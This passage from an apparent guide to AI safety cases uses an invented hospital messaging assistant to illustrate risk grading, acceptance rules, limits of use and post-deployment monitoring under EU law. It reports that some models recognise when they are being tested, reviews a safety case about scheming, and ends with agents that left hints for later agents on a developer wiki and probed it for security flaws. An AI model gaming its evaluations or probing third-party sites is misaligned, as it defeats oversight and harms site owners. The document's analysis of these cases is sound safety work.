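The numbers are indeed guesses, but a matrix or a verbal rating depends on the same guesses and hides them. In the example, anyone can see that the success rate is the most uncertain input and that a realistic trial to narrow it would be worth paying for. A developer that can't narrow its range should publish all of it. If the range crosses the limit of acceptable risk, the developer hasn't shown that the risk is acceptable.

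Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that each combines probabilities with firm guarantees against certain events. They consider such guarantees hard to give for current AI models, because nobody designed the models' inner workings piece by piece. Guarantees are easier to give for the parts around a model. For example, the hospital assistant's account has no permission to send messages, so nobody needs to estimate how likely the model is to send one by itself.

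### Grading the missed emergencies

The hospital group has measured most of its likelihoods, but it must choose a unit for them before it can use the military matrix. The assistant handles 7.3 million messages a year, of which 36,500 describe an emergency. A missed emergency can kill, so the group puts the hazard in category 1.

| Unit | Likelihood at 73 a year | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.001% | 1D, serious |
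| One emergency | 0.2% | 1C, high |
| One year of service | Practically certain | 1A, high |

All three rows describe the same 73 messages. The first makes the hazard look mild by including routine messages. The last is closest to the standard's unit, the system's life, but its grade would stay at 1A even if the group prevented nine in ten misses. The middle row, which uses the group's existing unit of exposure, is the most useful for comparing safeguards.

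Category 1 is also a cautious choice, because most missed emergencies don't end in death. To use an invented figure, if one in 20 did, the chance of a death would be 0.01% per emergency, and the grade would be 1D. The group has no estimate of the real share yet, so it treats every miss as a possible death and notes this beside the grade.

Now suppose the group adds a symptom filter. After a clinician has approved a reply, the filter checks the patient's message for signs of an emergency and holds back any reply that lacks emergency advice. In tests it catches 80% of the emergencies the assistant misses. If it fails independently of the clinicians, it also catches 80% of what they overlook:

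73 × 0.20 = 14.6 a year

That is 0.04% of emergencies, and the grade falls from 1C to 1D.

But the filter and the clinicians may well fail on the same messages. A patient who writes "my arm feels odd and I'm sweating a lot" mentions no obvious symptom, so both could miss the emergency. The assistant misses 730 emergencies a year, of which the clinicians catch 657 and overlook 73. A filter that catches 80% of the 730 could catch 562 of the 657 and only 22 of the 73. About 51 emergencies a year would then still be missed, or all 73 in the worst case.

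| Filter's catch rate on the clinicians' 73 misses | Left per year | Share of emergencies | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (independent) | 14.6 | 0.04% | 1D, serious |
| 30% | 51.1 | 0.14% | 1C, high |
| 0% (complete overlap) | 73 | 0.2% | 1C, high |

The boundary between the grades is at 36.5 a year, so the grade improves only if the filter catches more than half of the emergencies that the clinicians overlook. Its 80% test result doesn't show whether it does. Clinicians may also read less carefully once they know the filter is there. If their catch rate fell from 90% to 70%, even an independent filter would leave 43.8 missed emergencies a year, and the grade would be high again.

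### Rules for accepting a risk

The group needs an acceptance rule to decide whether a grade of "serious" still allows it to use the assistant. It should choose the rule before it knows the grade.

Under a fixed limit, the group accepts a risk if it is below a number set in advance, such as 20 missed emergencies a year. Outsiders can check this rule easily, and Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. But the number is partly arbitrary, and the group has no reason to improve once it is below the limit. A yearly total also becomes stricter as the service grows, while a rate per emergency would let the number of people harmed grow with the service.

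British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard engineers call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". An organisation has to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. Suppose the filter costs $300,000 a year. If its misses are independent of the clinicians' misses, it prevents 58.4 missed emergencies a year at about $5,100 each. If it catches only 30% of the clinicians' misses, it prevents 21.9 at about $13,700 each. Both prices are low when a life may be at stake, so the group should buy the filter even if the grade doesn't change. The weakness of ALARP is that the organisation paying for the safeguards usually also does the calculation.

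Under the third rule, a system is acceptable if it is no worse than the alternative. French railways have long used a version of this rule for new equipment. For the hospital, the alternative is clinicians who write every reply themselves. If they overlooked 0.3% of emergencies, or about 110 a year, the assistant would pass even without the filter. The rule prevents the group from rejecting an imperfect system in favour of something more dangerous. But few organisations have measured how well they performed before introducing the system, and a better average can hide a worse result for some patients, such as those who write in Spanish. AI developers often use a competitor's model as the alternative. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies measure their risk against each other, standards could weaken across the industry.

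| Rule | No filter: 73 a year | Independent filter: 14.6 | Overlapping filter: 51.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 20 a year | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| ALARP | Reject, because the filter is affordable | Accept if no other affordable safeguard is left | Accept if no other affordable safeguard is left |
| No worse than clinicians alone (110) | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Britain's Health and Safety Executive combines a limit on risk with a requirement to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). As a guide, it treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between those levels is tolerable only if it is ALARP. If patients write ten messages a year on average and one missed emergency in 20 is fatal, the average patient's yearly risk without the filter is one in 200,000, within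 the middle range. The risk could be many times higher for patients with a weak heart.

The hospital group would do well to copy this combination, using its limit of 20 a year as the ceiling and applying ALARP below it. The comparison with clinicians alone is still worth making, because the group needs to know what it would go back to if it switched the assistant off.

For now, row H-001 should be graded 1C per emergency, with every miss counted as a possible death. To lower the grade to 1D, the group would have to run the filter on real cases that both the assistant and a clinician missed. If the filter caught 15 out of 20, that would be fairly good evidence that it catches more than half, since a filter that caught exactly half would catch 15 or more in only about one in 50 such trials. At 0.2 such cases a day, collecting 20 would take 100 days, or longer if the group doesn't find them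 all.

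## Stating the limits of use and how long the conclusions hold

The grade of 1C for missed emergencies holds for adults who write in English or Spanish, for one version of the model, and for clinicians who read every draft. The hospital group must list these conditions under heading 10 of its report. It also needs a way to detect a breach of each condition and must decide how staff will respond.

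### What to limit

A limit on use restricts who may use the system and for what. The group first writes an intended-use statement, which for the invented assistant could be: "The assistant drafts replies to messages that adult patients send through the portal in English or Spanish. A clinician who reads the patient's language approves each draft before it goes out." The group then lists excluded users and tasks, such as children and replying to photographs of rashes. It also lists foreseeable misuse, which is use it doesn't want but has reason to expect, such as a mother writing about her son from her own account or a tired clinician approving ten drafts at once.

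A report states the limits of its evidence by saying whom and what the team tested, and under which conditions. Suppose the test contained 1,000 emergency messages, 120 of them in Spanish, and the assistant missed three of the 120. The miss rate for Spanish is 2.5%, close to the overall 2%, but with so few messages the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 7%. The report should print that range beside the 2%, because the intended use includes Spanish.

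A time limit specifies the system version the conclusion applies to and its coverage date, the last day whose events the report takes into account. It also lists the events that would make the conclusion expire early, such as a new model version.

Outside reviewers found gaps of all these kinds in a Google DeepMind safety case, as they describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the case covered only the model or its tools and memory as well, and they had to supply their own definition of severe harm.

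The reviewers also asked how long the safety case was supposed to hold and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The case relied on the models lacking certain abilities, but DeepMind was actively working to give them some of those abilities, since a model that understands its situation is also more useful. In DeepMind's defence, the reviewers couldn't establish whether it had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research.

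### Limits in medicine, aviation and nuclear power

Under US rules, a contraindication on a drug label is a situation in which the drug's risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. The manufacturer may list only known hazards, and writes "none" if it knows of none. Metformin, a common diabetes drug, is contraindicated in severe kidney disease, defined on the label as a filtration rate below 30 on a standard blood test. Doctors measure the rate before treatment and at least once a year, reconsider the drug if the rate falls below 45, and stop it below 30. The manufacturer reports missing evidence elsewhere on the label. For example, if it hasn't established that a drug is safe for children, it says so in the section on particular groups of patients, and a doctor may still prescribe the drug.

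Aircraft manuals also distinguish between limits and tested conditions. Pilots must obey the limitations section, and the most urgent limits are also marked on the instruments. In a Cessna 172S, a small propeller aircraft, a red line on the airspeed indicator marks 163 knots, the speed the pilot must never exceed. The handbook also lists 15 knots as the strongest crosswind in which test pilots demonstrated a landing, with a note that this figure is not a limit. A landing in a stronger crosswind may be safe, but the manufacturer hasn't shown that it is. When an AI developer writes "tested in English and Spanish", readers often can't tell whether they must not use the system in other languages or whether the developer just hasn't shown that it is safe in them.

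Nuclear operators go furthest in connecting limits with actions. A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of equipment or performance at which the plant may run. In one common US design, two separate trains of emergency cooling must be available while the reactor is running. If one fails and the operator can't repair it within 72 hours, the operator must shut the reactor down within the next six hours. The operator must also test the equipment on a schedule. Under a general rule, the operator must begin preparing for a shutdown within an hour if no written action covers the situation.

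Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to include most of this information in the instructions for use. They must state the intended purpose, the accuracy a deployer can expect, and the foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could create risks. They must also describe human oversight, the system's expected lifetime and any planned changes. Another article requires deployers to follow the instructions and to suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk. But the Act doesn't require providers to specify an action and a deadline for each limit. A provider could list "unusual phrasing" among the circumstances that affect accuracy and leave the hospital to work out what to do about it.

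### Deriving the hospital's limits from its ceiling

The hospital group's limit of 20 missed emergencies a year rules out live use without the symptom filter. With a filter that works independently of the clinicians, the expected total is 14.6. The margin between 14.6 and 20 determines how much each figure behind that estimate can change before the total exceeds the limit.

| Figure | Value in the report | Limit if the others stay the same |
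|---|---|---|
| Emergencies a day | 100 | 136 |
| Share the assistant misses | 2% | 2.7% |
| Share of those misses that clinicians catch | 90% | 86.3% |
| Share of the rest that the filter catches | 80% | 72.6% |

These limits aren't enough on their own, because the number of emergencies missed by both the assistant and the clinicians depends on their two miss rates multiplied together. If the assistant missed 2.4% of emergencies and clinicians caught 88% of those, both would be within their limits, but 21 emergencies a year would still be missed. The group therefore also needs a limit on that total.

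### The Epic sepsis model

A model can perform much worse than expected when the limits of the evidence are unclear, as a well-known case from American hospitals shows. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic patient records, offered hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, measured as how often the model scores a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it. Chance would give 0.5.

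In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of a sepsis model, a test by people other than the developer on patients the developer hadn't used. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model's accuracy was 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it raised an alert in 6,971 stays, including 843 of the 2,552 in which sepsis occurred.

detected: 843 / 2,552 = 33%

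alerts that were right: 843 / 6,971 = 12%

The model missed two in three patients with sepsis, and clinicians who investigated every alert would have found sepsis in about one in eight of the patients it flagged.

Epic had developed the model on records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, using a different definition of sepsis. It responded to the study by saying that hospitals need to tune the model before relying on it. If so, that was a limit on use, and Epic could have stated it in a form hospitals could check, such as a minimum accuracy that the model must reach on a hospital's own past cases before anyone switches on the alerts.

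Accuracy also depended on when the model made its predictions. In a 2024 study from the same university, accuracy was 0.87 when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 0.53 for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A doctor who orders a culture already suspects an infection, so much of the model's apparent accuracy came from predictions made too late to help. Readers could not have learned this from an evidence statement that omitted the timing.

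The model was also valid for only a limited time, which nobody had foreseen. When Covid-19 reached 24 American hospitals that used the model, the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21% within weeks, and Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train the new version on their own patients. The hospital group should likewise repeat the provider's test on its own patients' messages before the assistant goes live.

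### Tests that stop giving information

Developers of frontier models face a different problem when their tests saturate, meaning that models score so high that the tests can no longer separate a safe level of ability from a dangerous one. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its methods for assessing automated research were beginning to saturate. By August, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes, the company's best task-based tests had saturated.

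Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) reports that the model scored 0.59 on virology questions that include images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. This result can't support a claim that the model knows too little to be dangerous, and Anthropic doesn't make that claim. It treats the model as able to help significantly with known biological weapons and relies on safeguards instead.

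Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 stays below its threshold for novel weapons, partly because it considers the model weaker than the earlier Mythos 5. The two models scored about the same on the automated tests, but they differed in a small experiment that gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its one run. Opus 5 had two runs and delivered 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other.

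There were three runs in total, and the Opus runs used an early snapshot of the model, while most tests in the card used the final one. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't repeated the experiment at scale. It also left out expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, reasoning that Opus 5 doesn't go beyond Mythos 5. The three runs therefore support both the conclusion and the decision not to test it more thoroughly. Anthropic discloses all of this, so readers can judge how narrow the evidence is.

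Tests of a model's behaviour also provide weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluation company Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

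An invented calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a dangerous tendency, and a test would reveal the tendency 90% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 0.5%:

0.05 × 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95) = 0.005

Now suppose that a model with the tendency recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in them. The test reveals the tendency only 18% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance that the model has it from 5% to just 4.1%. This result depends on how often a dangerous model would recognise the test, which a developer can't learn by observing a harmless one. Thezvi makes a similar point in criticising Anthropic's view that test awareness only partly undermines its assessments. A report that relies on behavioural tests should state how often the model showed signs of recognising them and what the testers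 did to make them realistic.

### Coverage dates and the events that end a conclusion

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Risk Report covers the company's models and actions up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic published the August report on 14 August, and it covers the period to 15 July, the full 30 days earlier. The company released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, so the report lacked Anthropic's newest public model when it was published. Thezvi remarks that such a lag would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seems long.

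In the July system card for Opus 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as very low, but this conclusion was also soon outdated. Three weeks later, the cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise the Risk Report's rating to low, although Opus 5 had not changed. Anthropic used the new rating in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and cited the August report. Anyone who read only the July card would not have learned why its rating was in doubt.

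A dated note on the older document would solve this, and Anthropic has used such notes elsewhere. Three days after publishing its April risk assessment of Mythos Preview, it added a changelog, where it clarified that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system rather than the whole system.

Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and both events concern new models. If a safeguard turns out to have been missing, the policy generally allows the company to wait for the next regular report. The gap in the biological classifiers on the contractors' platforms ended in April, but the public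 did not learn of it until August.

The hospital group's list of events should therefore include failures and discoveries as well as new versions. The report's conclusion would expire if the provider changed the model, if the portal admitted children, if the group discovered that the filter had been off, or if another hospital reported a fault in the same version. The group should also keep every dated edition of its report unaltered, as Lucaj and colleagues recommend for technical documentation, so that people can later see what it knew when it approved the assistant.

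### Agreeing on changes in advance

If every update required a new report, the group maintaining the system would have a reason to put off useful fixes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem for medical devices with predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and the FDA authorises them together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

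The FDA asks for three parts in a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes each planned modification specifically enough that someone can verify it. A protocol sets out the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. An impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and they are voluntary. The FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

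A test that is too small would block good updates, and the provider would soon want to lower the standard. Suppose the provider of the hospital assistant plans to train it on more messages that describe symptoms indirectly, and has to show with 95% confidence that the new version misses less than 2.7% of emergencies. In a test with 1,000 emergencies, the new version could miss at most 18 and still pass. A version exactly as good as the present one would miss 20 on average, and would fail more than six times in ten. With 4,000 emergencies, the limit would be 90 misses, and the same version would pass almost nine times in ten.

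Such a plan suits changes that the provider makes itself. But the developer of the underlying language model may replace the model for reasons unrelated to hospitals, and the provider can't describe that change in advance. The provider can only promise to keep the old version running until the new one has passed.

### Limits in contracts and limits in software

The group can put a limit in a contract or build it into software. A contract can cover conduct that no program can observe, such as a provider's employee copying patients' messages for another project, but somebody has to notice the breach, and the remedy comes after the harm. Software can prevent a breach, but only if it can detect the condition the limit depends on.

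Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a format for limits that software can read. A Policy Card is a structured file that belongs to one deployed system. Each rule names who is acting, the action, what it applies to and the condition, and then allows the action, denies it or sends it to a person. An exception needs an approver, a justification and a time limit. The card also contains thresholds that trigger an audit or escalation, and rules for changing the card itself. For the hospital assistant, a few rules could be:

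| Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Write a draft | Adult's account, English or Spanish, listed version | Allow |
| Write a draft | Any other language | Send the message to a clinician |
| Open a patient's record | The record isn't the writer's own | Deny |
| Send a reply | Always | Deny |

Because the file has a fixed structure, a program can compare two versions and show which limit somebody loosened. A validator can also reject a card if its end date comes before its start date or if it has no threshold for automatic failure.

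Mavračić describes the card as setting out what an AI agent must and must not do. Like any written instruction, it can block an action only when a separate program checks each action against it. The validator checks the form of the rules, not whether a threshold is sensible. The abridged schema that Mavračić prints doesn't require validity dates, so a card without an expiry date could pass. The group should make the expiry date compulsory.

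The greater difficulty is that some conditions are hard to automate. A rule to send every emergency to a person requires software that recognises emergencies, and the assistant fails at that task 2% of the time.

### Rewriting "not for emergencies"

Many patient portals carry the notice "not for emergencies". As a limit of use, it leaves patients to judge what counts as an emergency, though they are the least able to, and it gives staff nothing to check or act on. The hospital assistant still receives 100 emergencies a day, often because patients don't recognise them as emergencies, as when someone mentions chest pain after asking about a prescription. The notice is still worth keeping because it may persuade some patients to call an ambulance.

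The group could replace it in the report with the limits below. The times and test intervals are invented, like everything else about the assistant.

| Limit | How someone checks it | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with urgent symptoms don't use the message box | Portal asks about chest pain, trouble breathing and similar symptoms first | A "yes" brings up the emergency number and a nurse's phone line at once |
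| A reply to a message with signs of an emergency contains emergency advice | Symptom filter, after the clinician's approval | Filter holds the reply; a nurse phones the patient within 15 minutes |
| The filter is running | Test message every 10 minutes | Portal holds all replies until a second clinician has read the messages |
| No message waits unopened for more than two hours | Clock on the queue | A nurse reads the waiting messages within 30 minutes |
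| Clinicians catch at least 87% of the assistant's misses | Planted drafts based on real misses | Fewer drafts per clinician from the next shift |
| Only a listed version writes drafts | Automatic check each morning | Drafting stops until the version passes the test |
| At most 20 missed emergencies a year in total | Monthly recalculation | Clinical safety officer decides within one working day whether to continue, and records why |
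| Anything else outside the intended use | Whoever notices it | Duty manager decides within an hour whether to stop drafting |

The last row copies the nuclear industry's general rule, with one difference. Shutting down a reactor usually makes it safer, but switching off the assistant may not make patients safer. Clinicians working without the assistant would overlook about 110 emergencies a year, or 22 if an independent filter also checked their replies. If the clinicians' catch rate fell to 85%, the assistant, the clinicians and the filter would together miss 21.9 a year. Switching the assistant off would then gain nothing, and it would be better to give clinicians more time per draft.

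If a faulty update makes the assistant miss every emergency, however, the group should stop the drafts at once, because two emergencies a day would get through even with the clinicians and the filter working normally. The group should therefore work out the risk of the fallback before choosing the action for each limit, and leave the filter on when it turns the assistant off.

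## Monitoring after deployment and revising the report

Post-deployment monitoring, which EU law calls post-market monitoring, means collecting evidence about a system in use and acting on it. The hospital group's limits come with checks for whether the conditions behind its conclusion still hold. Under heading 11 of its report, on monitoring, the group must also find out whether patients are harmed even when every condition holds, and whether any hazards are missing from the log.

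### From the hazard log to a monitoring plan

For each open row of the hazard log, the group chooses a signal, a sampling rate, a threshold, an owner and an action. A signal is something the group can observe that changes when the hazard gets worse. Emergency admissions among patients who recently got a routine reply are closely tied to the harm, but they come too late to help those patients. Clinicians' reading times change earlier but are weaker evidence, because a clinician who reads quickly may still read carefully. For a severe hazard, the group needs both kinds of signal.

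The group sets the threshold before it sees any data, and makes it tight enough to leave time to act before the limit is reached. The owner must be able to take the action the same day without asking permission. All entries below are invented.

| Hazard | Signal | Sampling | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-001, draft omits emergency advice | Review of messages and replies; emergency admissions within 48 hours of a routine reply | Messages flagged by a search program, plus 200 others a day; every such admission | Four misses found in a month | Clinical safety officer | Decide within a day whether drafting continues |
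| H-002, clinician approves a draft without reading it | Planted drafts that lack emergency advice | 10 a day | 13 of a week's 70 missed | Manager of the message service | Fewer drafts per clinician from the next shift |
| H-003, draft contains another patient's data | Automatic comparison of names and birth dates | Every draft | One case | Head of information security | Switch off the record search |
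| H-004, draft gives a wrong dose | Pharmacist's review | 50 drafts about medicines a day | Two serious errors in a week | Chief pharmacist | Stop drafts about medicines |
| Anything not in the log | Complaints, and a "something is wrong" button for clinicians | All of them, read weekly | One plausible new hazard | Clinical safety officer | New row in the log |

Each row may need more than one name. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a part of the Code that divides responsibility for a risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In the hospital, the manager of the message service would own H-002, an analyst would plant the drafts and count the results, an internal auditor would check the count, and the board would oversee all of them. If the manager also counted the results, the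 board might never learn of a bad week in a month with a long queue.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written a guide to monitoring plans. As Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* summarises it, a provider needs tools that capture and log indicators and raise alerts, and should combine continuous monitoring with periodic performance tests. In H-003, the comparison of names is continuous and the pharmacist's review is periodic. Either can stop working without anyone noticing. A month without alerts may mean that nothing went wrong or that somebody switched the comparison off, so the group should regularly test it with a fictitious draft that contains the wrong name. Such a gap can last a long time, as it did when classifiers were missing from Anthropic's contractor platforms.

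### What the samples can prove

Suppose reviewers check the replies to 3,000 emergency messages, about 30 days' worth, and find that every patient got emergency advice. By the 3 / n rule of thumb for tests without a failure, the miss rate after all safeguards is below 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence. But a 0.1% miss rate would mean 36.5 misses among the 36,500 emergencies in a year, and the group's limit is 20. To show by the same rule that the service is within the limit, reviewers would have to check about 5,475 emergencies, or 55 days' worth, without finding a miss. A service that performed exactly as expected, with 14.6 misses a year, would average 2.2 misses in that time and would have none only about one time in nine.

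Even with a full year of complete checks, the group probably could not show that the rate was below 20 a year. It would have to find 12 misses or fewer, and a service performing as expected would have about a 30% chance of that. Final misses are too rare to count quickly. The group learns faster by measuring the assistant and the clinicians separately, because each fails much more often than the whole chain does.

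Finding the 3,000 emergencies is the harder part. They are spread among 600,000 messages, so a reviewer who reads 200 random messages a day would find one emergency a day on average and need more than eight years to find 3,000. The search program from the exposure estimate flags 289 messages a day, including 90 of the 100 emergencies, so a reviewer who reads every flagged message reaches 3,000 emergencies in 34 days. Reading these and 200 random messages from those not flagged takes about one shift a day, at a minute per message.

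However, the assistant and the clinicians probably also overlook the ten emergencies a day that the program overlooks. Only about one in 2,000 of the unflagged messages is an emergency, so the 200 sampled at random each day include one about every ten days. The figure of 0.1% would hold for easily recognised emergencies but would be weak evidence about the rest. The admissions signal partly fills this gap, because a heart attack leads to an admission however vaguely the patient described it. The signal misses patients who go to another hospital or die at home.

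Planted drafts give a much faster answer about the clinicians. If their catch rate fell from 90% to 60%, they would overlook 40% of the assistant's 730 misses a year instead of 10%:

730 × 0.40 = 292

Without the symptom filter, 292 missed emergencies a year would go unnoticed instead of 73. An independent filter would reduce that to 58, still almost three times the limit. The increase would be hard to see on the wards because it amounts to fewer than one extra patient a day. It would be easier to see in the 70 drafts planted each week, of which clinicians would miss about 28 instead of seven.

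With the threshold at 13, a steady catch rate of 90% would set off a false alarm about one week in 50, and a fall to 60% would almost certainly set off the alarm in the first week. A fall to 85%, which is already outside the group's limit, would set it off only about one week in four. The group should therefore also total the missed drafts each quarter. Out of 910 planted drafts, clinicians would miss about 91 at a catch rate of 90% and 137 at 85%, and a threshold of 110 separates the two well.

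### How older fields watch their products

A company that sells a medicine writes periodic benefit-risk reports in an internationally agreed format. In the EU, it normally writes one every six months for the first two years on the market, yearly for the next two, and then every three years. In each report, the company estimates how many patients have taken the medicine since the last report and in total. It lists new, continuing and closed safety signals, adds results from studies and other countries' regulators, and weighs the benefits against the risks again. Each report has a data lock point, which is equivalent to a coverage date.

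AI developers could copy nearly all of this, starting with the exposure figures. The weakness is that doctors and patients report few side effects. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of underreporting and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. If the hospital relied on clinicians and patients to report failures, and they did so at the same rate, its 73 missed emergencies would produce about four reports a year, and the assistant would look very safe.

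US manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, normally within 30 days. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Jessica Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports involving AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed in 108 cases (25%), and in 148 (34%) the report contained too little information to tell. David Lyell and colleagues (2023) studied 266 events and found that most problems came from the data going into the device. Errors in how people used the device made up only 7%, but were about four times as likely to cause harm.

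Boris Babic and colleagues (2025) looked at reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for judging the devices' safety. Report forms designed for sudden failures, such as a pump stopping, are poorly suited to gradual ones. If a program reads X-rays slightly worse each year because the patients have changed, there is no single moment of failure to report, and each wrong reading looks like a normal one.

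Since 2021 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system or certain driver assistance features were in use within the preceding 30 seconds. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, praise the original one-day deadline for making quick recalls possible, but in 2025 NHTSA extended it to five days for the most serious crashes. The reports describe each crash in some detail but omit how far the company's vehicles drove, and a company with 40 crashes may be safer than one with ten if its vehicles drove much farther. Better monitoring also makes a company look worse, because companies whose cars transmit data automatically learn of more crashes than those that rely on customer complaints.

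American nuclear operators phone the regulator within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and generally have 60 days to submit a written report on the cause and the remedy. They report many events that hurt nobody, such as unplanned shutdowns. The IAEA runs an international exchange of event reports in addition to the national systems.

The best-known failure of this approach followed an event that people had reported and understood. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling but recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged his company to send new instructions to its other customers, but it had not done so by March 1979, when much the same sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

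### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout each system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. Providers must base this monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. Where relevant, they must also look at how the system interacts with other AI systems.

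The template for that plan is not final. The original law required the Commission to adopt a binding one by 2 February 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that legislators removed this requirement. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance that includes a template, three months before the main duties for listed high-risk uses begin. The Council of the EU, in a summary, describes the change as giving companies more flexibility, but it may also make monitoring plans hard for regulators to compare.

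Article 73 covers serious incidents. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* includes any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its system, and within the outer deadlines below. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

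| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | 15 days | National market surveillance authority |
| | Death | 10 days | |
| | Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office |
| | Death | 10 days | |
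| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | |
| | Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

If the hospital's assistant is a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. A death after a missed heart attack is instead reported to the authorities under medical device law, which has similar deadlines. Some providers, mainly those that built both the system and the underlying model, report to the AI Office rather than a national authority.

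The guidance on Article 73, which the law required by 2 August 2025, is also late. The European Commission published a draft with a reporting form and took comments until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared. According to another law firm, Hunton, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and downtime. On that reading, the assistant's failure to recognise an emergency would count as a malfunction, and the provider would have to report it if serious harm followed.

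Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists Articles 72 and 73 of the Act as applicable since 2 August 2026, because the postponement does not cover them. The rules that define a high-risk system were postponed, so it is unclear whom the two articles bind before December 2027.

### Incident reports for general-purpose models

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, already in force, to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that submitting one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies that signed the Code of Practice have also accepted the deadlines in the table. They must update their report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved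 and send a final one within 60 days of resolving it.

Incidents in 2026 tested these rules almost immediately. On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their models' attacks on other companies before disclosing them publicly, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received a formal report from OpenAI on another case, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). In that case, between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems stored results and left hints for later agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Some also probed the site for security flaws. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents.

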